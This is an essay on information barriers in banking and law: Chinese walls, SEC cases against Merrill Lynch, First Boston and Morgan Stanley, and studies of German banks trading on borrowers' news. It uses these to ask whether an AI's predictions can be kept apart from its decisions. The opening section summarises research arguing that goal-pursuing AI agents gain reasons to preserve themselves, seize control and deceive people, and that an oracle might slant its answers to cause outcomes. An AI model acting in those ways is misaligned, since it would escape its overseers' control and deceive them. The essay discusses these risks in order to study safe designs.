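# Can predictive knowledge be kept out of an AI's decisions? Evidence from information barriers in finance and law

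## Prediction, decision and what counts as a leak

An information barrier is the combination of rules, physical separation and monitoring that an organisation uses to stop knowledge held in one part from affecting decisions in another. Older finance texts call it a "Chinese wall", and Dolgopolov, in *Insider Trading, Chinese Walls, and Brokerage Commissions*, traces its arrival in American securities firms to the 1960s and early 1970s. Courts attempt something close to it when a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard. Some AI researchers now propose a similar division for AI systems, in which one part predicts the world and another part, or a person, chooses what to do. There is a long record of such divisions among people, but whether they can hold in AI systems is still largely untested.

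Suppose a bank has lent money to a manufacturer that is about to be taken over. The bank's lending desk knows about the takeover because loan contracts commonly require borrowers to tell their lenders about material changes to the business (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2026, *Know Your Customer*). The bank also has a trading desk that buys and sells shares with the bank's own money. News of the takeover is inside information, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines as precise, non-public information that would probably move a security's price significantly if it became public. The trading desk may still trade the manufacturer's shares, but it must do so as if nobody in the bank had heard the news.

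So one company, with one balance sheet, knows about the takeover but trades as though it did not. The question is whether an organisation or a machine can really do that.

### World models, policies and the systems built from them

The AI proposals start from the difference between a world model and a policy. A world model predicts what follows from a given state and action. Given the contents of a web page and a proposed click, for instance, it predicts the next page. *False Prophets* (2026), a paper on the security of these models, explains that the action can be purely hypothetical. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as a probability for each possible action, given the task and what the system has seen and done so far. A chess network that takes a board position as input and instantly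 proposes a move is a policy.

A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities or forecasts and takes no other action. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a predictor estimates how likely a proposed software patch is to repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Separate code compares those estimates with preset limits before the patch goes live. An agent selects actions to bring about outcomes, as does the program in this example that writes the patch and tries to install it.

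*Thinking inside the box*, a paper on controlling oracles, describes an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. One example would be a system with no internet connection that tells chemists which of their candidate molecules is most likely to be toxic. Such a system can still affect the world, because people act on its answers.

A tool AI analyses and recommends, while people choose and carry out the actions. The standard example is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) used this example. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity on the available data. The tool then displays that action,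 while the agent carries it out. Wherever programmers can isolate the calculation, they can choose which to build. Karnofsky also complained that writers on oracles had mostly imagined an agent locked in a box, with its own goals and a reason to get out, whereas his tool was supposed to have no goals.

The main argument for separating prediction from decision is that the danger comes from pursuing goals, and much less from knowledge. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain control over its surroundings, and that deceiving people can help with both. A system trained only to explain and predict would lack those reasons, yet its forecasts could still speed up research or be used to screen the actions that agents propose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, who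 are developing one such design called Scientist AI, add in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a system can predict a liar's behaviour accurately without lying.

The argument depends on prediction being separable from decision. Karnofsky thought it likely, though he said he was not highly confident, that intelligence inherently involves scoring possible actions as a step distinct from executing one. Zhu's account makes the separation look less natural. Unlike a bank's lenders and traders, who are different people, a policy and a world model can be the same network. A policy predicts the next action and a world model predicts the next observation, and a network trained on records of both can do either, depending on what it receives as input and what it must fill in.

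### Four ways to build a barrier

Barriers differ in where they intervene between the person or system that knows and the one that decides.

| What the barrier does | Among people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the knowledge from the decider | Lenders and traders have separate offices and separate files | Developers leave certain documents out of the training data |
| Tells the decider to disregard it | A judge instructs jurors to ignore a confession | A prompt tells a model to answer as if it did not know something |
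| Removes the knower's stake in the outcome | An arbitrator owns no shares in either company | Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its forecasts |
| Restricts what passes between knower and decider | Lenders may send traders only messages that a compliance officer has approved | The predictor may return one number and no text |

Keeping the knowledge away from the decider doesn't depend on the decider's self-control, and it is the arrangement that EU law rewards. Under the regulation, the bank's possession of inside information does not by itself count as use if the bank's procedures effectively ensured that neither the person who made the trade nor anyone else who may have influenced the decision had it. The bank must also not have nudged the trader in some other way. The clause about influence is broad enough that a manager who has heard about the takeover can defeat the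 barrier merely by raising the trader's budget for that week, without mentioning the deal.

An instruction to disregard information leaves it in the decider's head and relies on the decider not to use it. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2000), chose not to rely on this in share trading. Courts had disagreed over whether an insider had to have used inside information to be liable or only to have possessed it, and the SEC settled on awareness when it adopted Rule 10b5-1. It reasoned that a trader who is aware of inside information "inevitably makes use of the information", a strong claim that it offered as common sense, without experimental evidence. Several commenters wanted a general defence for traders who could show that they had not used what they knew, but the SEC refused, partly because such a defence would have made the rule less clear.

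Removing an adviser's stake in the outcome takes away their reason to slant the answer, though they keep their knowledge and may share it freely. This protects the decision-maker from manipulation. It does not solve the bank's problem, because a disinterested colleague who truthfully tells the trading desk about the takeover still breaches the information barrier.

A restricted channel limits how much information can get through. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, but that is enough to convey "buy". Haselmann and his co-authors describe a more awkward channel in the bank's risk management, which is allowed to see both sides of the barrier. Suppose the traders have bet on a fall in the manufacturer's shares when the risk managers learn of the takeover. The risk managers are not allowed to explain, but they have to set the desk's limits, and a sudden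 cut in the limit on that one share would give the traders a hint.

### The test for a leak

We write X for the permitted inputs, K for the barred knowledge and A for the action. To test for a leak, we hold X fixed, vary only K and see whether A changes. For the trading desk, X is market prices, published accounts and the desk's own research, K is whether a takeover is coming, and A is the trade. A purchase of shares involves a leak if the desk would not have bought the same shares with no takeover coming. The result doesn't depend on whether the deal goes through or the desk makes money.

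K, X and A stand for different things in an oracle. People consult an oracle for its predictions, so the barrier doesn't need to block those. The worry is that a capable oracle can also foresee what will happen once it gives a particular answer, and might choose the answer to bring about that result. K is then the oracle's knowledge of what its answers would cause, X is the evidence bearing on the question, and A is the answer. The same system holds K and chooses A, an arrangement with no close counterpart in a bank.

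People do not act identically every time, and nor do many AI systems, so the test has to compare probabilities. In the notation of information theory, a barrier that holds satisfies

I(K; A | X) = 0.

The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that learning one quantity tells an observer about another. The semicolon separates the two quantities, here K and A, and the vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression concerns what K and A have to do with each other once X is known. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) supplies the definition, which in these letters reads

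I(K; A | X) = H(K | X) − H(K | A, X).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The first term is an outsider's uncertainty about the barred news when the outsider knows only the permitted inputs. The second is the uncertainty left after the outsider also sees the trade. If the two are equal, the trade reveals nothing more about the barred news. Mutual information is symmetric, so the calculation gives the same result from news to trades as from trades to news. This helps an investigator who has only the trading records and the announcements that followed.

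The equation and the thought experiment can give different answers, usually because X was chosen badly. If X leaves out a legitimate input, such as a good analyst's hunch that the manufacturer is a takeover target, trades will track the news and the equation will indicate a leak that never happened. Counting the risk managers' new trading limit as a permitted input is the opposite mistake, because holding the limit fixed hides the route by which the news travelled. X should contain everything the decider may legitimately use and nothing that the barred knowledge has shaped. If an experimenter can assign K at random without changing X, leaving out the analyst's hunch no longer creates a false sign of a leak, because chance alone decides which traders get which news.

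### A worked example

Let K be good or bad news about a company, each with probability one half, and suppose that nothing in X indicates which. The trader either buys or sells. A trader who buys half the time, whether the news is good or bad, leaks nothing, and the mutual information between K and the trade is zero.

Suppose another trader buys 60% of the time when the news is good and 40% of the time when it is bad. This trader also buys half the time overall, so a count of purchases and sales looks normal. The leak becomes visible only when someone compares the trades with the news. The formula in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) measures it by dividing the actual probability of each combination of news and trade by the probability it would have if the two were unrelated, taking the base-2 logarithm, multiplying by the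 actual probability, and adding up the results.

| News | Trade | Actual probability | Probability if unrelated | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Buy | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.079 |
| Good | Sell | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.064 |
| Bad | Buy | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.064 |
| Bad | Sell | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.079 |

The total is about 0.03 bits a trade. A trader who always bought on good news and always sold on bad would leak a full bit, so this is roughly 3% of the maximum.

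Bits measure an average over many trades, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains why that makes them a poor guide to a single observation. For one trade, a more natural measure is how much better an observer can guess the news after seeing the trade. The observer is right half the time beforehand and 60% of the time afterwards, which is too small a difference for an investigator to build a case on. Over 100 trades, the leaky trader will be on the right side of the news about 60 times, but an honest trader does at least that well by luck in about one of every 35 such runs. Over 1,000 trades, the leaky trader will be right about 600 times and an honest trader about 500, and luck typically moves the honest trader's score by only about 16, so the pattern is unmistakable to anyone who has the records.

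The profits add up before there is proof of a leak. Suppose each piece of news moves the price by 2% and the trader puts €1 million on each trade. A correct trade earns €20,000 and a wrong one loses the same amount. If 60% of trades are correct, the average gain is €4,000 per trade, or €20 million over 5,000 trades. An honest trader would make nothing on average.

### Why leaks have to be inferred

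Haselmann and his co-authors write that a bank's internal information flows "cannot be observed directly". A remark in a lift leaves no record, and the people involved have every reason to keep quiet. A recording would prove that the news reached the trader, but a leak in the sense used here also requires that the trade would otherwise have been different. Nobody can check that by rerunning the week before a takeover with the same trader, the same prices and no deal.

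Investigators therefore compare large numbers of decisions made with and without access to the barred knowledge, which requires knowing how well people decide without it. In the German trading records that Haselmann and colleagues examined, banks as a whole traded in the right direction both before and after a corporate event in 25.7% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random trading. Because ordinary performance was so close to chance, a steady advantage in the shares of a bank's own borrowers would need an explanation, which could be a leak or the bank's legitimate expertise in its customers' industries.

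AI systems are easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter can give identical copies of a model the same permitted inputs, change one sentence of barred knowledge in the prompt, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. This is very nearly the leak test as stated. Knowledge that a model learned during training is harder to vary, because changing it means retraining the model or altering its internals, and either may change much besides K.

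## How financial firms separate those who know from those who trade

Suppose the company that wants to take over the manufacturer now hires the bank as its adviser. A small group of bankers, the deal team, will know the price and timing of the bid weeks before the public does. The bank also employs share traders, fund managers, and brokers who recommend shares to customers, and any of them could make money from the news. Large firms protect such secrets in broadly similar ways, though Varn (1984) noted in *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* that the details varied widely.

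### A secret's path through the bank

The deal team may discuss the bid only with colleagues who need to know about it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024) describes in detail how one bank wrote this into its rules. Morgan Stanley put employees who routinely received inside information on its private side and those who worked in the public markets on its public side. Employees could share confidential information only with colleagues who had a business reason to know it and no duties that might create a conflict of interest.

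Firms back up the rule with physical barriers and electronic monitoring. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) lists separate entrances, soundproof and opaque partitions, and the recording of employees' communications among the typical requirements. American regulators examined nineteen brokerage firms for a report published by the SEC (2012) and found that firms often monitored key cards and network access rights. Many also tracked which employees had opened confidential files.

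The deal team also has to tell the compliance department about the bid. A unit there, often called the control room, is above the barrier and keeps track of who knows what. It decides whether the news would matter to an investor and, if so, adds the manufacturer to a watch list. Traders don't see this list and carry on as before, while compliance staff look for suspicious trades in the manufacturer's shares. According to *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012), a summary of the examiners' findings for lawyers, control rooms sometimes heard about deals late, and some firms added a company to the list only once the client had formally hired them, which left a period when nobody was checking the trades.

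A restricted list is stricter. Once a company is on it, the bank's brokers may no longer recommend the shares and the bank stops trading them with its own money. But traders must see the list to obey it, and they can infer from a new name that something is about to happen. In the 1970s, the SEC suggested that a bank add a company as soon as it starts work that is likely to bring in inside information, before any arrives (Poser, 1988, *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?*). Traders can then infer from the listing that the bank has a client, but not what the client has told it.

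Sometimes the deal team needs a trader's help. When Morgan Stanley was considering buying a large block of shares from an investor, its bankers wanted to know how the market would react, and the traders knew the market best. The bank's rules allowed the bankers to bring a trader across the barrier, a step that firms call wall-crossing. The trader then could not trade the share for the bank or its customers, encourage anyone else to trade it or pass the information on. This keeps knowledge and decisions apart, because the trader who learns about the deal stops making decisions about the share. But it also stops someone who understands the share from trading it, which gives bankers a reason to ask traders informally, without wall-crossing them.

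Compliance staff compare trades by the bank and its employees with the watch list. They can't look only at the manufacturer's shares, because someone who knows about the bid can also profit through options, loans or funds that hold the shares. According to Pinedo, firms had generally widened their checks to cover more of these products.

Conversations are harder to check. The SEC's examiners found "a significant amount of informal, undocumented interaction" between people with inside information and people who could profit from it. At some firms, a senior executive received inside information from one unit while overseeing another that could trade on it, with few or no restrictions. The procedure also starts only when somebody reports the inside information. No firm told the examiners of any control that would detect a confidentiality agreement an employee had made by email or word of mouth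 without notifying the control room.

### What the firm gets in return

The law ordinarily treats what an employee learns at work as known to the employer. As Poser explains, a bank could therefore be liable for trading the manufacturer's shares even if the trader didn't know a bid was coming. Under this rule, a bank with hundreds of corporate clients would have to keep suspending its trading in their shares. But if the bank has an adequate information barrier, it may keep trading while another department holds inside information, provided that the person who decides on the trade doesn't know that information.

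In a 1961 ruling against the brokerage firm Cady, Roberts & Co., the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held that anyone with inside information must either disclose it or refrain from trading. One of the firm's employees sat on another company's board, where he learned of a coming dividend cut. He told a partner in the firm, who sold customers' shares before the announcement. The partner argued that he owed it to his customers to use what he knew, but the SEC rejected this.

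Information barriers entered American securities law as a result of a leak at Merrill Lynch. In June 1966 the aircraft maker Douglas told Merrill's underwriting department, which was preparing a bond issue for the company, that its profits would be much lower than it had forecast. The underwriters told the institutional sales staff, who told several large customers, and those customers sold their Douglas shares. Meanwhile, Merrill kept buying the shares for other customers who had not been told.

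Merrill settled with the SEC in 1968 without admitting the allegations and adopted a policy that barred its underwriters from passing on such news. The policy made exceptions for senior executives, the legal department, people working directly on the offering, research analysts whose views the underwriters wanted, and firms that might join the underwriting. The SEC accepted the policy but would not say in advance that it would "prove adequate in all circumstances".

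At that stage a barrier was a precaution that gave the firm no protection in court. The brokerage firm Shearson, Hammill tried to use its barrier as a defence in 1974. A customer alleged that the firm's salesmen had kept recommending the shares of a client, Tidal Marine, after its investment bankers learned bad news about the company. The trial judge rejected the defence, reasoning that Shearson had chosen to take on duties to both its banking clients and its brokerage customers and had to bear the commercial cost. An appeals court sent the case back for more fact-finding, partly because the parties disagreed about whether the barrier had kept the news from the salesmen. They settled before that question was resolved.

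The SEC first accepted a barrier as a defence in 1980, but only for takeover bids. Under its Rule 14e-3, a firm has a defence if the individual who made the investment decision did not know the information and the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent that individual from learning it. Even then, Poser notes, the SEC did not think that a barrier entitled a firm to trade for its own account. In 2000, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gives firms a similar defence for insider trading generally.

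Congress made the precaution compulsory in 1988 with the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act, which requires every brokerage firm to establish, maintain and enforce written procedures reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. The duty is now in section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, and SEC staff reviewed how firms were meeting it in 1990. A firm can breach this duty even if nobody misuses inside information. Lee and colleagues point out that regulators can prosecute a bank merely for failing to keep its barriers strict enough, and that they routinely impose large fines for it.

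The EU's version of the bargain is Article 9 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which, as described earlier, also covers anyone who may have influenced the trader.

### Whether a barrier deserves legal protection

Poser accepted that barriers prevent some leaks, but he objected to treating them as a legal defence because, twenty years after the Merrill Lynch settlement, he could find very little evidence about how well they worked. He suspected that at some firms the barrier was "a convenient fiction" for avoiding liability. People change departments, stay friends with former colleagues, and share lunch rooms and cars to work. He thought a securities firm would have to become a small police state to monitor all this properly. Some in the industry shared his doubts. In 1986, the New York Stock Exchange proposed letting brokerage firms own specialists, the dealers who could see other investors'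 pending orders, with barriers to keep the two apart. Six of the twelve industry representatives who commented opposed the plan because they expected the barriers to be ineffective.

Poser also objected to barriers that worked. A customer who buys a share on a broker's advice probably assumes that the broker's firm isn't withholding bad news about it, but a working barrier keeps such news from the broker. Senior executives pose another problem. If the barrier extends up to them, few people can see the whole business, and if it stops below them, the people with the most authority have information from both sides.

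The lawyers Lipton and Mazur, whose defence of barriers Poser quotes, thought the second problem had a simple answer. In their view, the barrier held as long as the people who made the final decision did not have the information, even if their boss did. This is workable, but it depends on the boss not pressuring anyone, and the examiners in 2012 were still worried about executives in that position.

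Varn's defence was narrower. He wanted courts to respect a barrier unless the firm had a marked economic conflict with the people suing it. If a broker recommends a share without knowing what the investment bankers know, the firm often has little to gain from the customer's loss. When the firm trades for itself, it gains directly at the expense of other investors, so Varn thought it should not trade the share at all. In his view, the bank in the example could let its brokers keep recommending the manufacturer's shares, but its own trading desk would have to stop trading them, however good the barrier was.

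The case for information barriers has always rested partly on the drawbacks of splitting the businesses into separate companies instead. An SEC study in 1963 doubted that separation could ever remove every conflict, and repeated a magazine's joke that each investor would end up with a personal broker forbidden to act for anyone else. Poser acknowledged that combined firms also have economies of scale and spread their risks.

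### Separating analysts from bankers

Poser also complained that barriers require employees to act against what they see as their own interests. In 2003 US regulators tried to change those interests at the largest investment banks. The banks' research analysts publish opinions on whether to buy a company's shares, and their colleagues in investment banking wanted favourable opinions because these helped win business from the companies. Investigators for New York's attorney general had found emails in which analysts privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public.

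Ten firms agreed to pay a total of about $1.4 billion. They also agreed that investment bankers would have no say in analysts' pay, that analysts would report to different managers, and that analysts would stop helping bankers pitch for business. The main aim was to keep the bankers' wishes from influencing the analysts' published opinions, which is a different problem from keeping a takeover secret. Because analysts can usually guess what the bankers want them to write, the settlement relied heavily on removing the reward for writing it.

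Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared analysts' recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Optimistic recommendations became less common, and analysts whose bank had business ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to be optimistic about it. Those analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations, so some pressure remained. The changes can't all be attributed to the settlement, because the industry's own regulators had introduced similar rules in 2002 and the collapse of technology shares had given every analyst reason to be less optimistic.

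### How barriers have failed

The investment bank First Boston had a barrier, a restricted list and lifts that didn't stop at the floor where its takeover bankers worked. Poser describes how information still reached its traders in January 1986. The insurer CIGNA told First Boston's bankers that it might add more than $1 billion to its reserves against claims, which was bad news for its shares, and the bank's lawyers put CIGNA on the restricted list. On the morning of the announcement, a banker told a research analyst about it so that the analyst would be free to answer questions later that day. The analyst told the head share trader, who had a copy of the restricted list but did not check it before selling the bank's CIGNA shares and buying options that would gain if the price fell.

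The New York Stock Exchange's surveillance staff spotted the trades. First Boston neither admitted nor denied the SEC's charges, but it gave up its profits and paid a penalty under a 1984 law that allowed penalties of up to three times the gain. The banker's conversation with the analyst had a legitimate purpose, and Merrill Lynch's 1968 policy included an exception for similar conversations. Banks need such exceptions to do their work, and separate floors and lifts can't stop information from leaking through them.

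Morgan Stanley's failure lasted three years. An investor who wants to sell tens of millions of shares at once often invites banks to bid secretly for the whole block, because traders who hear about the sale may sell first and push the price down. At 1:35 p.m. on 19 March 2019, a large shareholder in the American company Invitation Homes emailed Morgan Stanley to invite a bid, and thanked Pawan Passi, the head of its syndicate desk, for keeping the discussion confidential. In the same minute, Passi phoned a hedge fund manager in London.

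Between 2:10 and 4:03 the fund bet about $22 million on a fall in the shares, which closed 1.3% below their price at 2:10. Morgan Stanley then bought 43 million shares, sold 2.5 million of them to the fund and made about $3.4 million on the block. The 1.3% fall reduced the value of the 43 million shares by roughly $13 million, though the fund's trades may have caused only part of it. The tip also helped the bank win the business, because funds that had bet on a fall would need shares to close their bets. Morgan Stanley could therefore count on a buyer and offer the seller a better price than it would otherwise have risked. The SEC found 28 transactions of this kind, with profits of $138 million.

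Those tips went to outsiders, but the barrier inside the bank also failed. When the syndicate desk asked the bank's own share traders for help with pricing, it formally brought them across the barrier if the sale was going to be registered with the SEC, but usually not otherwise. Traders who were not brought across remained free to trade, and they sold short some of the same shares (a bet that the price would fall) while the desk was still negotiating. The SEC found that the bank had failed to keep information about the blocks from the traders, but it did not find that the information caused their sales. It faulted the bank for not scrutinising the trades well enough to tell whether it had.

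One of these short positions did set off a compliance alert. The traders had built it on 16 and 17 February 2021. The syndicate desk was negotiating the purchase of the block on both days, and the bank bought it after the market closed on the 17th. When the bank reviewed the alert almost a year later, it still concluded that trading on inside information was "therefore not possible", because the block had changed hands outside market hours.

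The SEC (2024) announced that Morgan Stanley had agreed to pay more than $249 million, part of which payments in a parallel criminal case would cover. The bank dismissed Passi, and the SEC fined him $250,000 and barred him from parts of the industry. The SEC did not explain in the order or the announcement what first prompted the investigation.

Shared passwords weakened the information barrier at Virtu, a trading company that executed orders for large investors and also traded for itself. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial Inc. and Virtu Americas LLC* (2023), between January 2018 and April 2019 practically anyone at the company could open a database of customers' completed orders using two widely shared sets of usernames and passwords. Completed orders can help a trader guess what a customer will do next, because large investors often spread a purchase over several days.

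Virtu said that it volunteered the problem during a routine SEC examination and that the access was only hypothetical, according to Sidley Austin's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023). Nobody can check whether the access was only hypothetical. Investment Executive reported that the SEC alleged Virtu had not tracked who opened the data and so could not determine whether its traders had used it.

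The case settled in December 2025, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). Virtu's brokerage business accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a court order not to violate section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including the charge that Virtu had misled customers about its barriers. The law firm Alston & Bird told clients in *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) that weak controls can lead to enforcement without evidence of misuse. Nobody showed that the information changed any trade, so the penalty is not evidence of a leak in the sense used here.

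Anderson (2026), in *SEC Virtu Deal Previews Risks Of Nonpublic Info In AI Models*, asks what happens when an AI model contains nonpublic information, a question on which there is little legal doctrine. If a firm trains a model on its customers' orders, the model's forecasts may carry traces of those orders to everyone who uses it. The firm can't lock these traces behind a better password, as it could with a database, because they aren't stored in a separate file.

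In these cases, news escaped through a conversation the bank needed to have and through a manager who gained by passing it on, and a shared password left customer data exposed. The cases are good evidence of how barriers fail but poor evidence of how often, because only detected failures are on record. First Boston's trader sold on the day of a major announcement, when surveillance staff would naturally look, but a trader who was right 60% of the time instead of half, like the one in the worked example, could go unnoticed for years. Morgan Stanley reviewed a suspicious trade and closed the file, so without the SEC's investigation the barrier would have appeared to work.

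The 2012 examinations were broader. Examiners reviewed the controls at nineteen firms, including six of the largest, instead of looking only at known leaks. But a firm's controls don't reliably show how its staff behave. Staff at a firm with poor records may still keep its secrets, and First Boston's head trader sold a company's shares days after the company went on the firm's restricted list.

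## What trading records show about leaks inside banks

Trading records come closer than court cases to showing how often barred knowledge affects trades. Two recent studies each examined nearly complete records of a market, and they reached opposite conclusions. Haselmann and colleagues concluded that German banks traded on information from their lending desks. Lee and colleagues found no general sign that information crossed the barriers between currency dealers and investment funds owned by the same banking groups.

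Most of the earlier research found leaks. In 2008 Massa and Rehman reported that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from a bank in the same group. Chen and Martin found in 2011 that after a bank lent to a company, the bank's analysts forecast the company's profits more accurately relative to other analysts. In the same year Ivashina and Sun found that institutional investors that had joined loans shared among several lenders earned unusually high returns on shares around major changes to the loans' terms.

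Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu disagreed in 2012, after examining individual trades by the clients and market makers of investment banks that were advising on deals. (Market makers are dealers that stand ready to buy from and sell to customers.) They found little evidence of informed trading before takeovers or profit announcements, and argued that this cast doubt on studies that used coarser data, typically the lists of shareholdings that large American investors file every quarter. A quarterly list can't show whether a fund bought shares the day before an announcement or two months before. None of these studies used data from after 2013, so they provide little evidence of how well barriers have worked since regulators tightened the rules in response to the 2008 financial crisis.

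### German banks and their borrowers

Banks in Germany had to report all their trades to the financial regulator, BaFin, and their larger loans to the central bank. Supervisors had never linked the two sets of records. Haselmann and colleagues linked them for 2012 to 2017, which gave them about 168 million trades by 47 banks in the shares of 618 companies. They treated a bank as a company's main lender if it was the largest lender or provided at least a quarter of the company's loans. They then collected 39,994 corporate events, such as profit announcements, takeovers and legal disputes, and worked out what each bank had bought or sold in the two weeks before each event.

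A main lender might trade a borrower's shares well because it has good traders or knows the industry. The researchers therefore made two comparisons at once. Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example issues a profit warning. They compared its main lender's trades before the warning with other banks' trades in the same shares. They also compared the lender's trades in the manufacturer with its trades in companies in the same industry that it did not lend to. In simplified notation, their equation is

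N = β₁L + β₂(L × G) + event effect + bank-and-industry effect + error.

N is the bank's net purchases, in hundredths of a percent of all the company's shares. L is 1 if the bank is the company's main lender and 0 if it isn't. G is 1 if the share price rose relative to the market when the news came out and 0 if it fell. The event effect accounts for anything that influenced all banks before that event, and the bank-and-industry effect accounts for each bank's usual habits in an industry. β₁ is then the lender's extra buying before bad news, and a negative value means extra selling. β₂ is how much larger the lender's extra buying is before good news than before bad news. Without a leak or some other advantage in predicting the news, β₂ should be about zero.

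Across all events, β₂ was 0.03. It was 0.20 for unscheduled news about profits or dividends, such as profit warnings, and 0.31 for unscheduled news that moved the price by more than 2%. The researchers found no effect for smaller surprises. Skilled analysts should do better with events they can prepare for than with surprises, so the pattern is hard to explain by skill. For companies about to be taken over, like the manufacturer, β₂ was 0.23. Within a month of good news, the lenders had sold most of what they had bought.

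These are small amounts of stock. The average company in the sample was worth about €2.2 billion, so 0.31 hundredths of a percent is roughly €68,000 of shares. The €68,000 is an average that includes the many cases in which a bank didn't trade.

The direction of the trades is easier to interpret. Before large unscheduled events, banks that were not the main lender traded in the right direction 49.7% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. Main lenders did so about 9 percentage points more often, close to the leaky trader's 60% in the worked example. If traders who had the news always traded in the right direction and all the others guessed, the news would have had to reach the trading desk in about 18% of cases to produce this result.

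Main lenders also did better on the stricter measure, which requires a bank to trade in the right direction both before and after the event. Around large unscheduled events, other banks met it 25.8% of the time, barely better than chance, and being the main lender added 6.2 percentage points.

Over a quarter, a main lender made about €400,000 more from trading a borrower's shares than from trading those of another company. Main lenders had 11 borrowers on average, so the typical gain per bank was around €4.4 million a quarter. On companies they didn't lend to, banks lost an average of about €66,000 per company each quarter. These figures come from the 33 banks that reported their holdings and cover 2014 to 2017. Comparing the same bank and company with and without the lending relationship gave a stricter estimate of the gain, about €800,000, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

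### Inside information or expertise

A bank that understands a company well should do so before the first loan and for some time after the last one. Haselmann and colleagues therefore followed the same bank and company over time. β₂ was 0.27 while the bank was the company's main lender and close to zero at other times. The estimate for the period after the relationship ended is weak evidence by itself, because its margin of error includes 0.27. The combined estimate for the periods before and after is more precise, and its margin of error excludes values above about 0.17.

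The advantage also grew with the bank's share of the company's loans. β₂ was 0.09 when the researchers counted every lender and 0.45 when they counted only banks that provided at least half of the loans. German law requires a bank to obtain financial information before it lends, and the effect was more than three times as strong in the quarter after a large new loan as at other times for the same bank and company.

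These results could also mean that a bank simply pays closer attention to a company while it has money at stake. A further test addresses this better by looking at events that involved both a borrower and an unrelated company. Suppose the manufacturer plans to buy a supplier that has never borrowed from the bank. The lending desk may hear about the plan from the manufacturer, and the trading desk could then profit by buying the supplier's shares. In such events, the borrower's main lender was about 20 percentage points more likely than other banks to make a well-timed trade in the unrelated company. It had no advantage around that company's other events.

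This test used only 742 observations, and a bank that followed the manufacturer closely might sometimes guess which supplier the manufacturer would buy. But the effect appears only when a borrower is involved, which is hard to explain unless news came from the lending side. The evidence for leaks is strong, although the researchers never observed anyone passing on information.

### Signs of concealment

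Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin described in its annual reports for 2012 to 2017 involved price moves of more than 10%. The lenders' advantage also disappeared at about 10%. β₂ was 0.34 for unscheduled news that moved the price by 2% to 6% and 0.40 for moves of 6% to 10%, but close to zero for larger moves. The researchers interpret this as banks avoiding events likely to attract the regulator's attention. To do that, the traders would have needed a rough idea of how far the price would move. Alternatively, the lenders may not have known about the biggest surprises in advance.

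Main lenders also tended to build their well-timed positions from many small trades, even after the researchers controlled for position size. The same bank traded differently in the same company depending on whether it was the main lender at the time. Traders have an innocent reason to split a large order, which would otherwise move the price against them, but that reason applies whether or not the bank lends to the company. However, a trader with unusually good information has more to lose from a price move, so the small trades are consistent with concealment but don't prove it.

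Other traders seem to have suspected that main lenders had inside information about their borrowers. Banks can trade on an exchange, where the other side doesn't know who they are, or directly with a firm that does. When main lenders traded their borrowers' shares directly, they got worse prices than on an exchange, by a little over a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. The lenders did more of their trading in these shares on exchanges before large pieces of good news, but the researchers found no such preference before bad news.

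### How a trading limit can carry news

If news did reach the traders, some of it may have come through risk managers, who are above the barrier, rather than from a lender. Banking regulators want risk managers there because a bank that lends to the manufacturer and also owns its shares could lose on both at once. Both the international Basel III rules and the German rules that implement them therefore require a bank to manage its risks centrally, which means combining information that insider-trading rules require it to keep separate. The lending desk estimates how likely the manufacturer is to default, the risk managers use that estimate to set limits for the whole bank, and the traders have to stay within those limits.

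Haselmann and colleagues had no records of trading limits, so they looked at cases where a risk manager would have had the most reason to step in, such as when the traders had bet against a borrower's shares and good news was coming. The table gives the main lenders' extra net purchases, in hundredths of a percent of the company's shares, in the two weeks before a large unscheduled event.

| Bank's position 15 days before the event | Before good news | Before bad news |
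|---|---|---|
| Had bet on a fall | 0.81 | 0.17 (could be chance) |
| Owned shares | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| No position | 0.04 (weak evidence) | −0.03 (could be chance) |

The lenders bought most heavily before good news when they had already bet on a fall. Before bad news, they sold shares they owned but didn't place new bets on a fall. A tighter limit would produce this pattern, because it can force traders to reduce a position but can't make them open a new one. A trader who had heard the bad news directly could have made money by betting on a fall. However, such bets are harder to place than ordinary purchases, and the lenders' advantage was generally weaker before bad news.

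Limits explain the good-news results less well. Lenders that already owned shares bought more of them, and a risk manager worried about the bank's exposure would have had no obvious reason to encourage that. A tip from a colleague would explain both those purchases and why traders closed bets that were about to lose money. The researchers consider it plausible that the information passed through risk management, and acknowledge that direct tips could have produced the same pattern.

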